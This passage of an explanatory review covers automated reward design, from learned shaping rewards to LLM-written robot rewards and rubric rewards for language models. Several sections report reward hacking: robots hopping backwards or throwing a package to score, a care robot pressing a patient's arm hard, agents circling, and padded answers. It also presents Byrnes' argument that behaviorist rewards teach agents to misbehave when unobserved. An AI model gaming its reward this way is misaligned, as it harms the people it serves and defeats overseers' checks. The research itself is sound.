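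The learned rewards also carried over to different learners, though all of these experiments were in grid worlds. The reward still helped after Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the movement actions, added diagonal moves, and replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning, probably because it depended on where the agent ended up and not on which action it took. This result was not guaranteed, since Booth and colleagues had found almost no agreement between two algorithms about which handwritten rewards were best. Methods that transfer a trained policy did badly once the actions were reversed. But when nothing had changed, one of them, RL², did better than the learned reward because its agents did not have to start from a random policy.

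### Correcting a reward that someone wrote

Designers often have a shaping reward already and do not know whether it is any good. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, keep the designer's reward $f$ and learn only how much to trust it in each situation:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

The outer loop adjusts the weight $z_\phi$ to raise the main reward $r$. The method, BiPaRS, has three versions, which differ in how they estimate the weight's effect on the policy. One uses the single-update formula above, one also tracks the effect through all earlier updates, and one feeds the weight to the policy as an input, so the effect can be computed directly.

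The main test was a cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The main reward is −1 when the pole falls and zero otherwise. With a shaping reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole, nearly every method did well. Hu and colleagues then penalised those pushes by 0.1 instead. Agents that simply added this penalty to the main reward never learned to balance the pole. In the version of the task with continuous forces, two of the three BiPaRS variants reached about 180 steps and the third reached 130. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus.

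In these tests, a much simpler method that used a single learned weight for all situations learned faster than BiPaRS when the advice was entirely good or entirely bad. Separate weights for each situation helped more only when Hu and colleagues made the advice good for a pole leaning right and bad for a pole leaning left.

Hu and colleagues' tests on simulated robots are the most instructive about intent. The shaping reward favoured low torque in the joints. They took it from work on safety constraints, where limiting torque was part of what the designer wanted, but they state that they cared only about the main reward. On two of the robots, Hopper and Walker2d, BiPaRS raised the torque. This was a success in the experiment because low torque held the score back. But if a designer had wanted gentle movements and put the torque term only in the shaping reward, the outer loop would have removed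 it.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, go further and learn weights for both the main and the auxiliary reward, plus a free term of their own. Their method, BARFI, also replaces the single-update gradient. It trains the policy until it settles at some $\theta^*$ where the average update $\Delta$ is zero. If the reward parameters $\phi$ change a little, $\theta^*$ has to shift so that $\Delta$ stays zero:

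$$\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \phi} + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta^*}\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta^*}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \phi}$$

Multiplying this by the policy gradient of the main reward gives the outer gradient for the end of training instead of the next step. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every policy parameter, so BARFI approximates its inverse with a series. The method also requires training to converge. In the two-action task, $\theta$ would keep growing unless the designer added a penalty on large values.

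Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with adding the auxiliary reward directly and with adding a potential-based version of it. In CartPole, the balancing task described earlier, the maximum score here is 500. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the best score is about 1.

| | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, reward for speed |
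|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the potential-based row for CartPole, the agent failed with good advice and performed perfectly with bad advice. The advice was a bonus for particular actions, but the theorem of Ng and colleagues covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. Gupta and colleagues extended the formula to $\gamma\, r_{\text{aux}}(s',a') - r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$. Over the rest of the episode, these terms sum to $-r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$, provided the final potential is zero. The action that the designer recommends therefore looks worse by exactly the size of the bonus.

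They also prove that when the potential depends only on states, potential-based shaping leaves a plain policy-gradient agent's average update unchanged and can make its updates noisier. The guarantee still holds, but such an agent may gain nothing from the shaping.

BARFI did well in every column. In a grid world with 100 points at the goal and a misguided bonus of 50 for entering the centre, it learned to penalise the centre, and the agent stopped circling there. But Gupta and colleagues call an auxiliary reward misspecified if adding it changes the best policy for the main reward. By that definition, a penalty for pressing hard on a patient's arm would be misspecified whenever pressing hard earns points. In one of their tests, a running robot was penalised for the torque in its joints. When they made the penalty four times as large, only BARFI and a close variant still made progress. Whether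 that result is desirable depends on why the designer raised the penalty.

### Reward agents and later work

The experiments described above date from 2018 to 2023 and use small networks and algorithms that were standard then. Bahrpeyma's survey covers later work. In one line of work, the reward comes from a second agent. A team led by Haozhe Ma (not the Ma behind *Eureka*) published such a method in 2024. The reward agent observes what the policy agent does and gives it a reward at each step, which is added to the sparse main reward. The reward agent also learns by reinforcement learning, and its own reward is the policy agent's improvement on the task, so the method doesn't need to differentiate through the policy update. The team reported faster and steadier learning on robot-control tasks with sparse rewards, but proved nothing about whether or where the two agents' learning converges.

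Other methods in the survey use progress in simpler ways. In one from 2025, a teacher program adjusts the weights of several auxiliary rewards as the student improves. The reported results were better than with manual rewards, both in simulation and on a real off-road vehicle. Another method checks the success rate after every block of episodes and revises the reward if the rate is below a threshold.

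Bahrpeyma sorted 21 methods of dynamic shaping by what drives the changes and by what their inventors could prove. None both chose its reward by measured return and kept the exact guarantee that the best policy stays the same. He does not think the two are incompatible in principle, but for plain policy-gradient agents, the result of Gupta and colleagues suggests why no method did both. If a potential leaves the average policy update unchanged, then $\nabla_\eta \theta'$ averages to zero, so the outer loop cannot learn a reward with that guarantee.

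### Searching without gradients

An outer loop can also improve rewards without computing gradients. It trains agents on many candidate rewards, keeps the candidates whose agents score best, varies them and repeats. This works even if the reward or the training algorithm isn't differentiable, and the score reflects the whole of training instead of one update. In 2010 Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector searched for rewards with genetic programming, which evolves small programs by recombining and mutating the successful ones. AutoRL, from Google researchers, later tuned the weights of a robot's reward terms, with a training run for each candidate set of weights.

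The best-known case is DeepMind's agents for the video game *Quake III*, published in 2019. They played capture the flag in teams, and the main reward was for winning. The game also has scoring events, such as tagging an opponent who carries the flag. Each agent in a population learned by reinforcement learning from its own internal rewards for these events, while an evolutionary outer loop favoured the internal rewards of agents that won. Hu and colleagues note that the agents reached human-level play. People had chosen the list of events, and evolution set only the reward for each one. Wang and colleagues also used a list of events but set the rewards with gradients, because they considered that evolutionary search required too much computation.

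In the two-action task, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the probability of A after one update from 0.562 to 0.568. An outer loop would need about 50,000 test episodes for each of the two rewards to see that difference at twice its standard error. In practice, searches compare rewards whose effects differ by more than this, but training runs also vary by chance. Bahrpeyma gives this as a reason for caution about any method that compares rewards by their training results.

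### From learned rewards to learned update rules

A reward affects the agent only through the algorithm that turns it into policy updates, and the same outer loop can learn that algorithm too. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), a network takes in the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and 30 numbers that the agent outputs in each situation. It then outputs how the agent should change its action probabilities and those 30 numbers. The outer loop adjusted the network to raise the return of many agents in toy environments. The numbers had no preassigned meaning, but they came to encode predictions of future reward, much like the value estimates in human-designed algorithms. Although the network was trained only on grid worlds and simple chains of states, the resulting rule could also train agents on Atari games.

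DiscoRL, which Oh and others at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, applied the idea on a far larger scale. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that one version of its rule was learned by training on 103 games designed by people, which took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. The rule then stays fixed while new agents train with it.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, asked in November 2026 whether the games themselves could be random. He built 16 of them from neural networks with random weights. Half of the reward was for agreeing with a random strategy, and half was a random score for the next state. A rule trained on these games for 224.8 million steps beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the evaluation, including six designed by people. In *Lunar Lander*, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, training the rule raised the average return from −185 to 47.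 DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015, reached 188 and beat the trained rule on all six human-designed games. Scores also varied widely between agents. In *Space Invaders*, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, and two scored 19 and 34. The rule was trained only once, so it is too early to say whether the approach can compete.

The rewards in those 16 games had no purpose, yet agents learned from them an update rule that works elsewhere. A better update rule makes an agent better at raising whatever reward it gets, but it also makes the process harder to inspect. Zheng and colleagues could map their learned reward and see that it favoured unvisited squares, while Oh and colleagues had to fit separate models to the 30 numbers to find out what they represented.

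### The comparison with evolution

Singh and colleagues took the two-level picture from biology, where natural selection is the outer loop, the number of descendants is the score, and an animal's drives are the training reward. Their experiments support one part of this analogy, showing that an outer loop that selects only for score can produce rewards for other things, such as a penalty for thirst or a bonus for visiting new places. Agents with these rewards do better than agents that learn from the score alone.

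Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's innate drives, builds a larger argument on the comparison in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). He observes that a reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect on what the agent becomes. Yet a 300-page textbook may spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on maximising it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where AI-related research concentrates on how the brain learns and neglects the innate drives it learns from. Byrnes expects that a very capable agent with the wrong reward would be indifferent to whether people live or die. But human drives lead to compassion and respect for norms, at least some of the time. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he takes this as proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless, so people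 should find out how these reward functions work.

As his main hint about the answer, Byrnes argues that human drives respond to thoughts as well as to visible behaviour and the state of the world. A person can feel bad about the suffering of someone far away, even with nobody watching. He calls rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world "behaviorist", and argues that they will eventually teach a capable agent to misbehave in secret. For example, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, since the reward function cannot react to a lie that nobody notices. Almost every measured objective in the methods above is behaviorist.

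Byrnes explains this with the example of a spider. A genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that the animal merely knows is nearby. If the penalty stopped whenever the spider was out of sight, the animal could end it by closing its eyes. In his account, the brain has a component that learns what usually accompanies the direct signal and then triggers the penalty at the mere thought of a spider. He proposes something similar for compassion, where the component learns from people who are physically present and stops updating when nobody is there, so experience with absent people cannot undo what it learned. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes says that it needs much more data. He also concedes that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because they define the term differently.

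In this comparison, evolution has counterparts to the training reward and the measured objective, but not to the intended goal, because nobody intended anything by it. People value compassion now, but selection favoured it, if it did, because it led to more descendants, and spite came about in the same way. The existence proof therefore shows that a reward function can lead to compassion, but not that an outer loop would find such a function, unless the score happened to favour compassion too.

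Evolution also shows that a reward can stop serving its original purpose when the world changes. An addictive drug triggers the brain's reward without increasing the number of descendants. Byrnes is more interested in people who refuse the drug because they foresee the addiction, and in those who take medication that blocks its effect. In effect, they edit their own reward function to suit what they have come to want. Most people would call that wise, but a programmer whose agent did the same would no longer know what the agent was going to pursue.

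Byrnes also contrasted a person who learns to drive in about a week with the years and billions of dollars spent on self-driving cars. A commenter on the first post replied that most of the difference comes from eyes and muscles shaped by evolution, years of everyday experience, and a century of redesigning roads for human drivers, not from a better reward function. The objection is fair, and it limits what we can expect from copying the brain's rewards alone.

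Another commenter asked whether a computer search could find good reward functions, for example in simulated worlds where many agents have to cooperate. Byrnes answered that theory has to come first. A search only helps if the candidates include some rewards that lead to agents people would want around, and nobody yet knows how to write down such a set. He expects trial and error to be necessary for details such as how strong each drive should be, because people at either extreme of most drives suffer for it. But the test world will always differ from the real one. An agent might develop compassion for other AIs and none for humans, and a score for how well the agents treated each other would not reveal that gap.

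## Can a language model write the reward, and does a high score mean it wrote the right one?

The searches in the previous section all needed a person to choose the form of the candidate rewards. A language model can instead choose the terms itself and write the reward function as a short program, given a description of the task and of the simulator's variables.

### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents one round of Eureka's method on a button-pressing task from Meta-World, a set of table-top exercises for simulated robot arms. The language model received a task description and information about the environment, but not the benchmark's own reward. It wrote eight candidate rewards, all of which passed a check for programming errors. The standard algorithm PPO then trained a policy on each of them for a million steps. The policies' task success rates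 ranged from 0% to 89%.

Eureka keeps only the winning reward, which in this run was a sum of named terms, including one for reaching the button, one for pressing it and one for staying centred. The language model received the values of these terms at several points during training and used them to write a revised version. These values can show faults that a success rate cannot. For example, if the term for reaching climbs while the term for pressing stays at zero, the arm has probably learned to hover near the button, and the revision can focus on the last few centimetres.

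When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the task score instead of the full report, Eureka's average result on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

### What Eureka's rewards were worth

In the original Eureka experiments of 2023, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times, so each task used up to 400 candidate rewards. The rewards found this way beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average gain of 52%. The comparison favoured the human rewards in that the training algorithm's settings suited them, but it also favoured Eureka, which had picked its rewards using the same score on which they were compared.

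On the nine tasks where Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones, most correlated only weakly, and the harder the task, the weaker the correlation. In a few cases, Eureka's reward correlated negatively with the expert's but trained a much better policy. Singh and colleagues had similarly found that the best reward in their grid world did not resemble the score. These results make it hard to check a reward by comparing it with an expert's, because a large difference need not be a fault.

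Human knowledge still helped. When the search started from a human reward instead of from scratch, the resulting reward beat both the human reward and the ordinary Eureka reward on every task tested, even where the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them.

Eureka also acknowledged that the task score might not match what people want, and reported a small test. A simulated humanoid had to learn to run. A person watched the result and described in words what to change, and this description replaced the automatic report. Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then compared a video of this robot with a video of one trained on the best ordinary Eureka reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. Its task score was lower, so an ordinary search would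 have discarded it.

Much of the later work refines the search for rewards but doesn't change the score used to judge them. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: looking for unfamiliar terms, making small stabilising changes, and combining good rewards. The system keeps the five rewards with the highest task scores so far. On six robot tasks, on a scale where the human reward counts as 1, its rewards averaged 2.49 and Eureka's averaged 1.46. But more than half of R2E's total comes from one task, opening a cabinet, on which the human reward hardly works. Over the other five tasks, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13. Other systems save computing time. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests candidate rewards on stored recordings before training any policy.

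### Choosing by score or by video

Methods are called supervised if they use the benchmark score during the search, as Eureka does, and unsupervised if they don't. Most unsupervised methods rely on a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to judge videos of the trained policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists twelve methods that revise rewards after training, nine supervised and three unsupervised.

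*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, an unsupervised method developed in response to policies that reach the goal in the wrong way. In the paper's main example, a humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. A policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target, which counts the same as pushing it when measuring the success rate.

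RDA has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks, seven in this case. After each round of training, GPT-5 looks at videos of the policy, scores every subtask between 0 and 1 and explains each score. The search keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code. In one round, the robot moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box 0.5 and noted that the hand contact was weak. The revised code multiplied the reward for forward motion by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so the robot earned nothing for forward motion if one hand was off the box.

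The policy reached full task success early in the search, when it scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Further rounds raised that score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Over four humanoid tasks, the average instruction-following score was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. In a separate test on two tasks, adding video analysis to a Eureka-style search raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the video.

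Lee and colleagues got these scores by having another model, GPT-4.1, grade the videos, with no human graders. The difference between throwing a package and pushing it is easy to see, so the improvement on that task is probably real. But both the model that guides the search and the model that grades the result would miss a fault that does not show on video.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried another way to do without a given score. In their system, LEARN-Opt, the language model also writes the metrics, as three small evaluation programs based on the task description. These programs vote on the best reward. On all five robot tasks, the average LEARN-Opt run produced a reward that did worse than the simulator's default, as did the average Eureka run in the same experiment. The best of ten LEARN-Opt runs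 beat the default on three tasks. But Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best run using metrics they had written themselves, so a designer who wants this result still needs a trusted score.

### Fourteen methods, one set of conditions

Papers in this field usually test a new method with their own choice of tasks, language model and training algorithm, which makes the results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, rebuilt 14 published methods in one program, called BIRD, and ran six of them under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, except for CARD, which trains one candidate at a time. The 21 tasks came from four collections: Meta-World, the MuJoCo simulator (simple simulated bodies), Assistax (a care robot that assists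 a patient) and HumanoidBench (a human-shaped robot that has to walk or crawl).

The methods performed surprisingly similarly. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards side by side, did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. No other method was consistently and clearly better than another. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than expected, given that it used about a tenth of the training. In the original REvolve, people compare videos to decide which rewards to keep. BIRD used the automated variant, which relies on the benchmark score instead, so the result does not show what human judgment would have added.

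The team then switched 30 design choices on, one at a time, in up to three methods on nine tasks. Most made no clear difference, including many of the team's own ideas. Four helped:

- training keeps several snapshots of each policy, and the search judges the snapshot that earned the most under the candidate reward, instead of the last one;
- the language model gets its feedback as a summary;
- the search ranks candidates by task success;
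- the language model sees the last four turns of the conversation.

Each additional round helped less, probably because later revisions mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. The team also compared generating 16 candidate rewards in a single round with spreading them over several. The number of rounds made no difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On three of the harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback seems to help when the first attempts fail. Feedback did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own, by a standard measure of distance between rewards.

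Finally, the team tried to build a better method from simple parts. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one beat RDA's success rate by 0.21. In that configuration, called ERA-U, the language model describes its design idea before writing code, and the judge receives the robot's measured state as well as the images. A second method, ERA-S, is the same except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal instead of by video. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and the order held when the team left out the tasks used for development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA.

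ERA-U searches for a reward without access to benchmark scores. But the team used those scores to decide which of the 24 configurations to keep, so the scores still shaped the method indirectly.

### What two people saw in the videos

Two of the researchers then watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated every clip from one to five for completion (how fully the robot did the task) and most clips for naturalness (how closely the robot's way of doing the task matched what they expected). The table gives the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation between the human completion ratings and the benchmark.

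| Collection | Tasks | Clips | Benchmark average | Human average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 5 | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 5 | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 2 | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Human ratings and benchmark scores largely agree on Meta-World, where raters can see whether a button has been pressed. The correlations are low on Assistax and HumanoidBench, for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the raters were too generous. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot, and they could not see the force of contact. The benchmark scores were based on better information. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark scores were too high because the reward function rewards being upright and moving forward,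 even when raters did not consider the motion walking or crawling.

Of the 67 policies trained for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. Reinforcement learning often finds strange movements, so the team also wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned a comparable reward. The fault therefore lies in the benchmark's reward, which researchers had written by hand, and any search that uses this reward to measure success has the same fault.

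These experiments also produced the care robot, described in the first section, that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough force to cause severe pain. Its policy scored well on the benchmark's main reward but badly on a second Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences. The search did not use this second reward, although it was a better measure and was available in the same software.

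Both raters worked on the paper and knew the study's purpose. On the few clips that both rated, they agreed well about completion (a correlation of 0.83 on 24 clips) but less about naturalness (0.54 on 17). The estimate for Assistax is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. The study used only one language model, and all its tasks were robot control. The correlations could change a good deal with more raters and tasks, but anyone can check the backward-hopping script without a rater by running it and watching.

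Whether low naturalness is a failure also depends on what the designer wants. An ugly gait may be acceptable if the robot only has to cover ground. Natural movement matters a great deal in a robot that handles patients, but a task description such as "scratch the itch" leaves that requirement out.

### How far a video judge can replace the score

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the same clips to test a model as a judge, comparing Claude Opus 5's completion ratings with the benchmark scores. For policies with low or middling scores, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings were. For high-scoring policies, the model's ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. An unsupervised search guided by the model's ratings would therefore have trouble telling a good policy from a very good one.

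This comparison measures the model against the benchmark score, though, which the study itself found unreliable on HumanoidBench. A model that correctly gave a low rating to a robot that hops backwards would be counted as wrong. Part of the 0.42 may therefore reflect correct judgments by the model, but we can't tell how much from the averages.

The researchers found other problems only by looking for them. The model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome just as it scored any others, so the researchers rendered those clips again from a better angle. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. They advise giving a video judge numbers that the video doesn't show, such as speed in a running task, and ERA-U does this in part. Providing contact force would also help, but someone would have to think to include it.

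### How a written reward goes wrong

*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a May 2026 audit by five independent researchers, looked at the reward code itself. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, wrote the rewards. Most of the tasks are small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Two faults kept recurring. The audit calls the first reward flooding, where the code gives a small reward at every step and the total outweighs the reward for finishing. One reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward, so fifty steps added up to a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Human designers made the same mistake in 1998 with the bicycle that circled its starting point. The second fault is misreading the interface. Actions in this grid world are numbered, with 0 meaning "turn left",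 but some rewards treated the numbers as compass directions. Others looked up information that the environment does not provide.

The audit's remedy is a cycle of short trial runs. After 500 episodes, a program computes the success rate and average reward, checks for common failure patterns and passes a warning to the language model, which rewrites the code. This happens up to three times before full training begins. In one run, the first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, so holding the key for 45 steps added as much reward as the two milestones together. The trial run with this reward reached 29% success. The first revision removed the bonus for holding the key and reached 67%, the next reached 78%, and full training on the final version reached 99%.

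The averages over ten runs look impressive:

| Task | No added reward | One attempt by the model | After refinement | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

LavaGap, in which the agent has to avoid lava, is a reminder that an added reward can do harm, since the agents did best there without one. On the other two tasks refinement seems to be a large success. But the comparison isn't fair to the single attempt, because the refined version also came with a list of common mistakes to avoid. The audit therefore repeated the experiment on two tasks with a full description of the interface and the same warnings for both versions. It added two stronger models, and each pair started from the same initial reward:

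| Model | Task | One attempt | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Refinement did better in five of the six rows, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With ten runs per row and results that often jump between near 0% and near 100%, the test could easily miss a real effect. But much of the original gain came from telling the model what to avoid, which takes one paragraph in the prompt and no training runs. The complete description of the interface also eliminated the misreadings in every reward the experiment used. A rival method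 with the same budget did at least as well as refinement with Haiku. It writes two rewards, picks the better one and revises it twice without any diagnosis.

The automatic warnings also caused problems. The program reported reward hacking whenever the average reward was high and the success rate was low. On KeyCorridor, agents did better with this warning switched off (100% against 71%, though from only three runs each), perhaps because it had led the language model to discard rewards that were beginning to work. Two running tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero every time and issued the warning, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. The researchers found the cause and replaced the rule with one based on the trend of the return. This stopped the false warnings, but the robots did not run clearly better. On one of the two tasks,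 training longer on the default reward beat every version of refinement.

### How much the code reveals

A person can read and edit a reward written as code, but not one encoded in a neural network's thousands of weights. Someone who sees that the code gives 0.02 for every step forward can quickly work out that it rewards walking in circles, and can delete the line. They can also tell from RDA's revised code that a robot with one hand off the box gets no reward for pushing it.

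But reading has to be careful, because names can mislead. Ma and colleagues print a reward for a simulated hand that turns an object, as an example of how Eureka improves its code. One of the new terms bears the name "angular velocity penalty". For an object that turns at a speed $\omega$ above 0.5, the term changes the reward by

$$-0.2\, e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

At a speed of 0.6 this deducts about 0.12 points, but at 1.5 it deducts only about 0.001, so the supposed penalty on fast rotation almost disappears when the object rotates fast. The term may still have helped training, or it may have had no effect. Readers who rely on its name will expect the wrong behaviour. A search that selects rewards by score has no mechanism for correcting this mismatch.

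Even a careful reader can't fully predict behaviour from the reward code, because it also depends on what the policy discovers in training. All eight rewards for the button task looked like sensible programs and passed the same checks, yet their success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The HumanoidBench reward for walking is based on upright posture, a speed of one metre per second and low effort. Most people would consider this a fair description of walking, but the robot hopped backwards. Omissions are even harder to spot, because a reward that doesn't limit force has no line about force for a reader to notice.

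There is also too much code for anyone to read. The main experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* consisted of about 1,500 searches, most of which trained policies on 40 rewards, so the language model wrote tens of thousands of reward functions. A person could read the one reward that each search returns, but by then the score or the video judge has already rejected the others, including any that would have produced a slower and gentler robot.

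## How are auxiliary rewards learned for language models, and how are they exploited?

For most of what people ask of language models, the reward has to come from somebody's judgment, because no program can count how good a piece of medical advice is the way a simulator can count how often a robot presses a button. Training needs far more judgments than people can give, so developers train or prompt other models to supply them.

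### Learning from comparisons

People find it hard to mark answers consistently out of ten, and easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, where $r(x,A)$ is its score for answer $A$ to prompt $x$. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these scores to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

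If the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula predicts that people choose A 69% of the time. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. It is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if the person chose A and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ if the person chose B, and training shifts the two scores further in the second case. If 80% of people prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Adding 5 to the score of every answer changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

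The formula does not account for why people chose as they did. If they pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best fit gives the longer one about 0.41 extra points. A policy trained on this reward model can gain those points by padding its answers. The answers then become less like the ones people compared, and the scores become less reliable. This is called over-optimisation.

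### Rewarding the steps

A reward model of this kind gives one score for the whole answer. In a long mathematical solution, that score does not show where the policy went wrong. A process reward model scores every step instead. It can learn from steps that people have labeled right or wrong, but labeling is slow. When a program can check the final answer, it can also score the steps, which takes less human work. The program stops a solution after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and records how many attempts reach the right answer.

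Suppose six of eight attempts to finish a solution succeed from the end of step 3, but only one of eight succeeds from the end of step 4. The two steps get labels of 0.75 and 0.125, and step 4 probably contains a mistake. A network then learns to predict these labels from the text, so it can score new solutions without the extra attempts.

Such a score is in effect a potential function over unfinished solutions. If every step earns its own score, a solution padded with twenty safe, trivial steps earns more than a good one with five. Rewarding only the change in the score, as in potential-based shaping, avoids this. But the labels measure whether the model tends to succeed after a step, so an incorrect step that it usually recovers from is still labeled as good, whatever the reward formula.

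### Why developers add signals together

Each learned signal covers part of what matters, and developers usually combine several. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) train medical models on a judge's marks plus 0.3 times the result of a reading test, in which a small language model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the medical model's response. The test shows whether the facts can be found in the response, whereas the marks depend on how the judge interprets each requirement.

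Extra signals can also break ties between responses. The GRPO algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and learns nothing from them when they all get the same reward. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked an existing training method at five points and found such ties on 27% to 44% of the test prompts.

Adding signals together also determines how much of a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. If the reading test has a weight of 0.3, a response that gains 0.4 on the test can lose 0.12 on the judge's score and still get the same total reward. Whoever picks the weight often doesn't ask whether that trade is acceptable. The distinction between main and auxiliary reward is less clear here too, since the sum of the learned signals may be the entire reward.

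### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually specific to the prompt, each with a weight. It replaces a single overall judgment of quality. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, but most training sets are too large for that, so a language model writes the criteria instead. The model is typically instructed to work out from the task what a good answer must contain, and to state each requirement so that a reader can check it separately.

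A judge model then reads the prompt, the response and the criteria, and decides for each criterion whether it holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response earns those points by avoiding them. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

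Suppose the prompt asks why the Moon has phases. Answer A explains that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that we see this half from changing angles as the Moon orbits Earth. Answer B also mentions the orbit and the lit half, but adds that Earth's shadow covers the rest. It then lists the new moon, crescent, half moon and full moon, and gives the cycle's length as 29.5 days.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
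|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the Moon orbits Earth | 3 | yes | yes |
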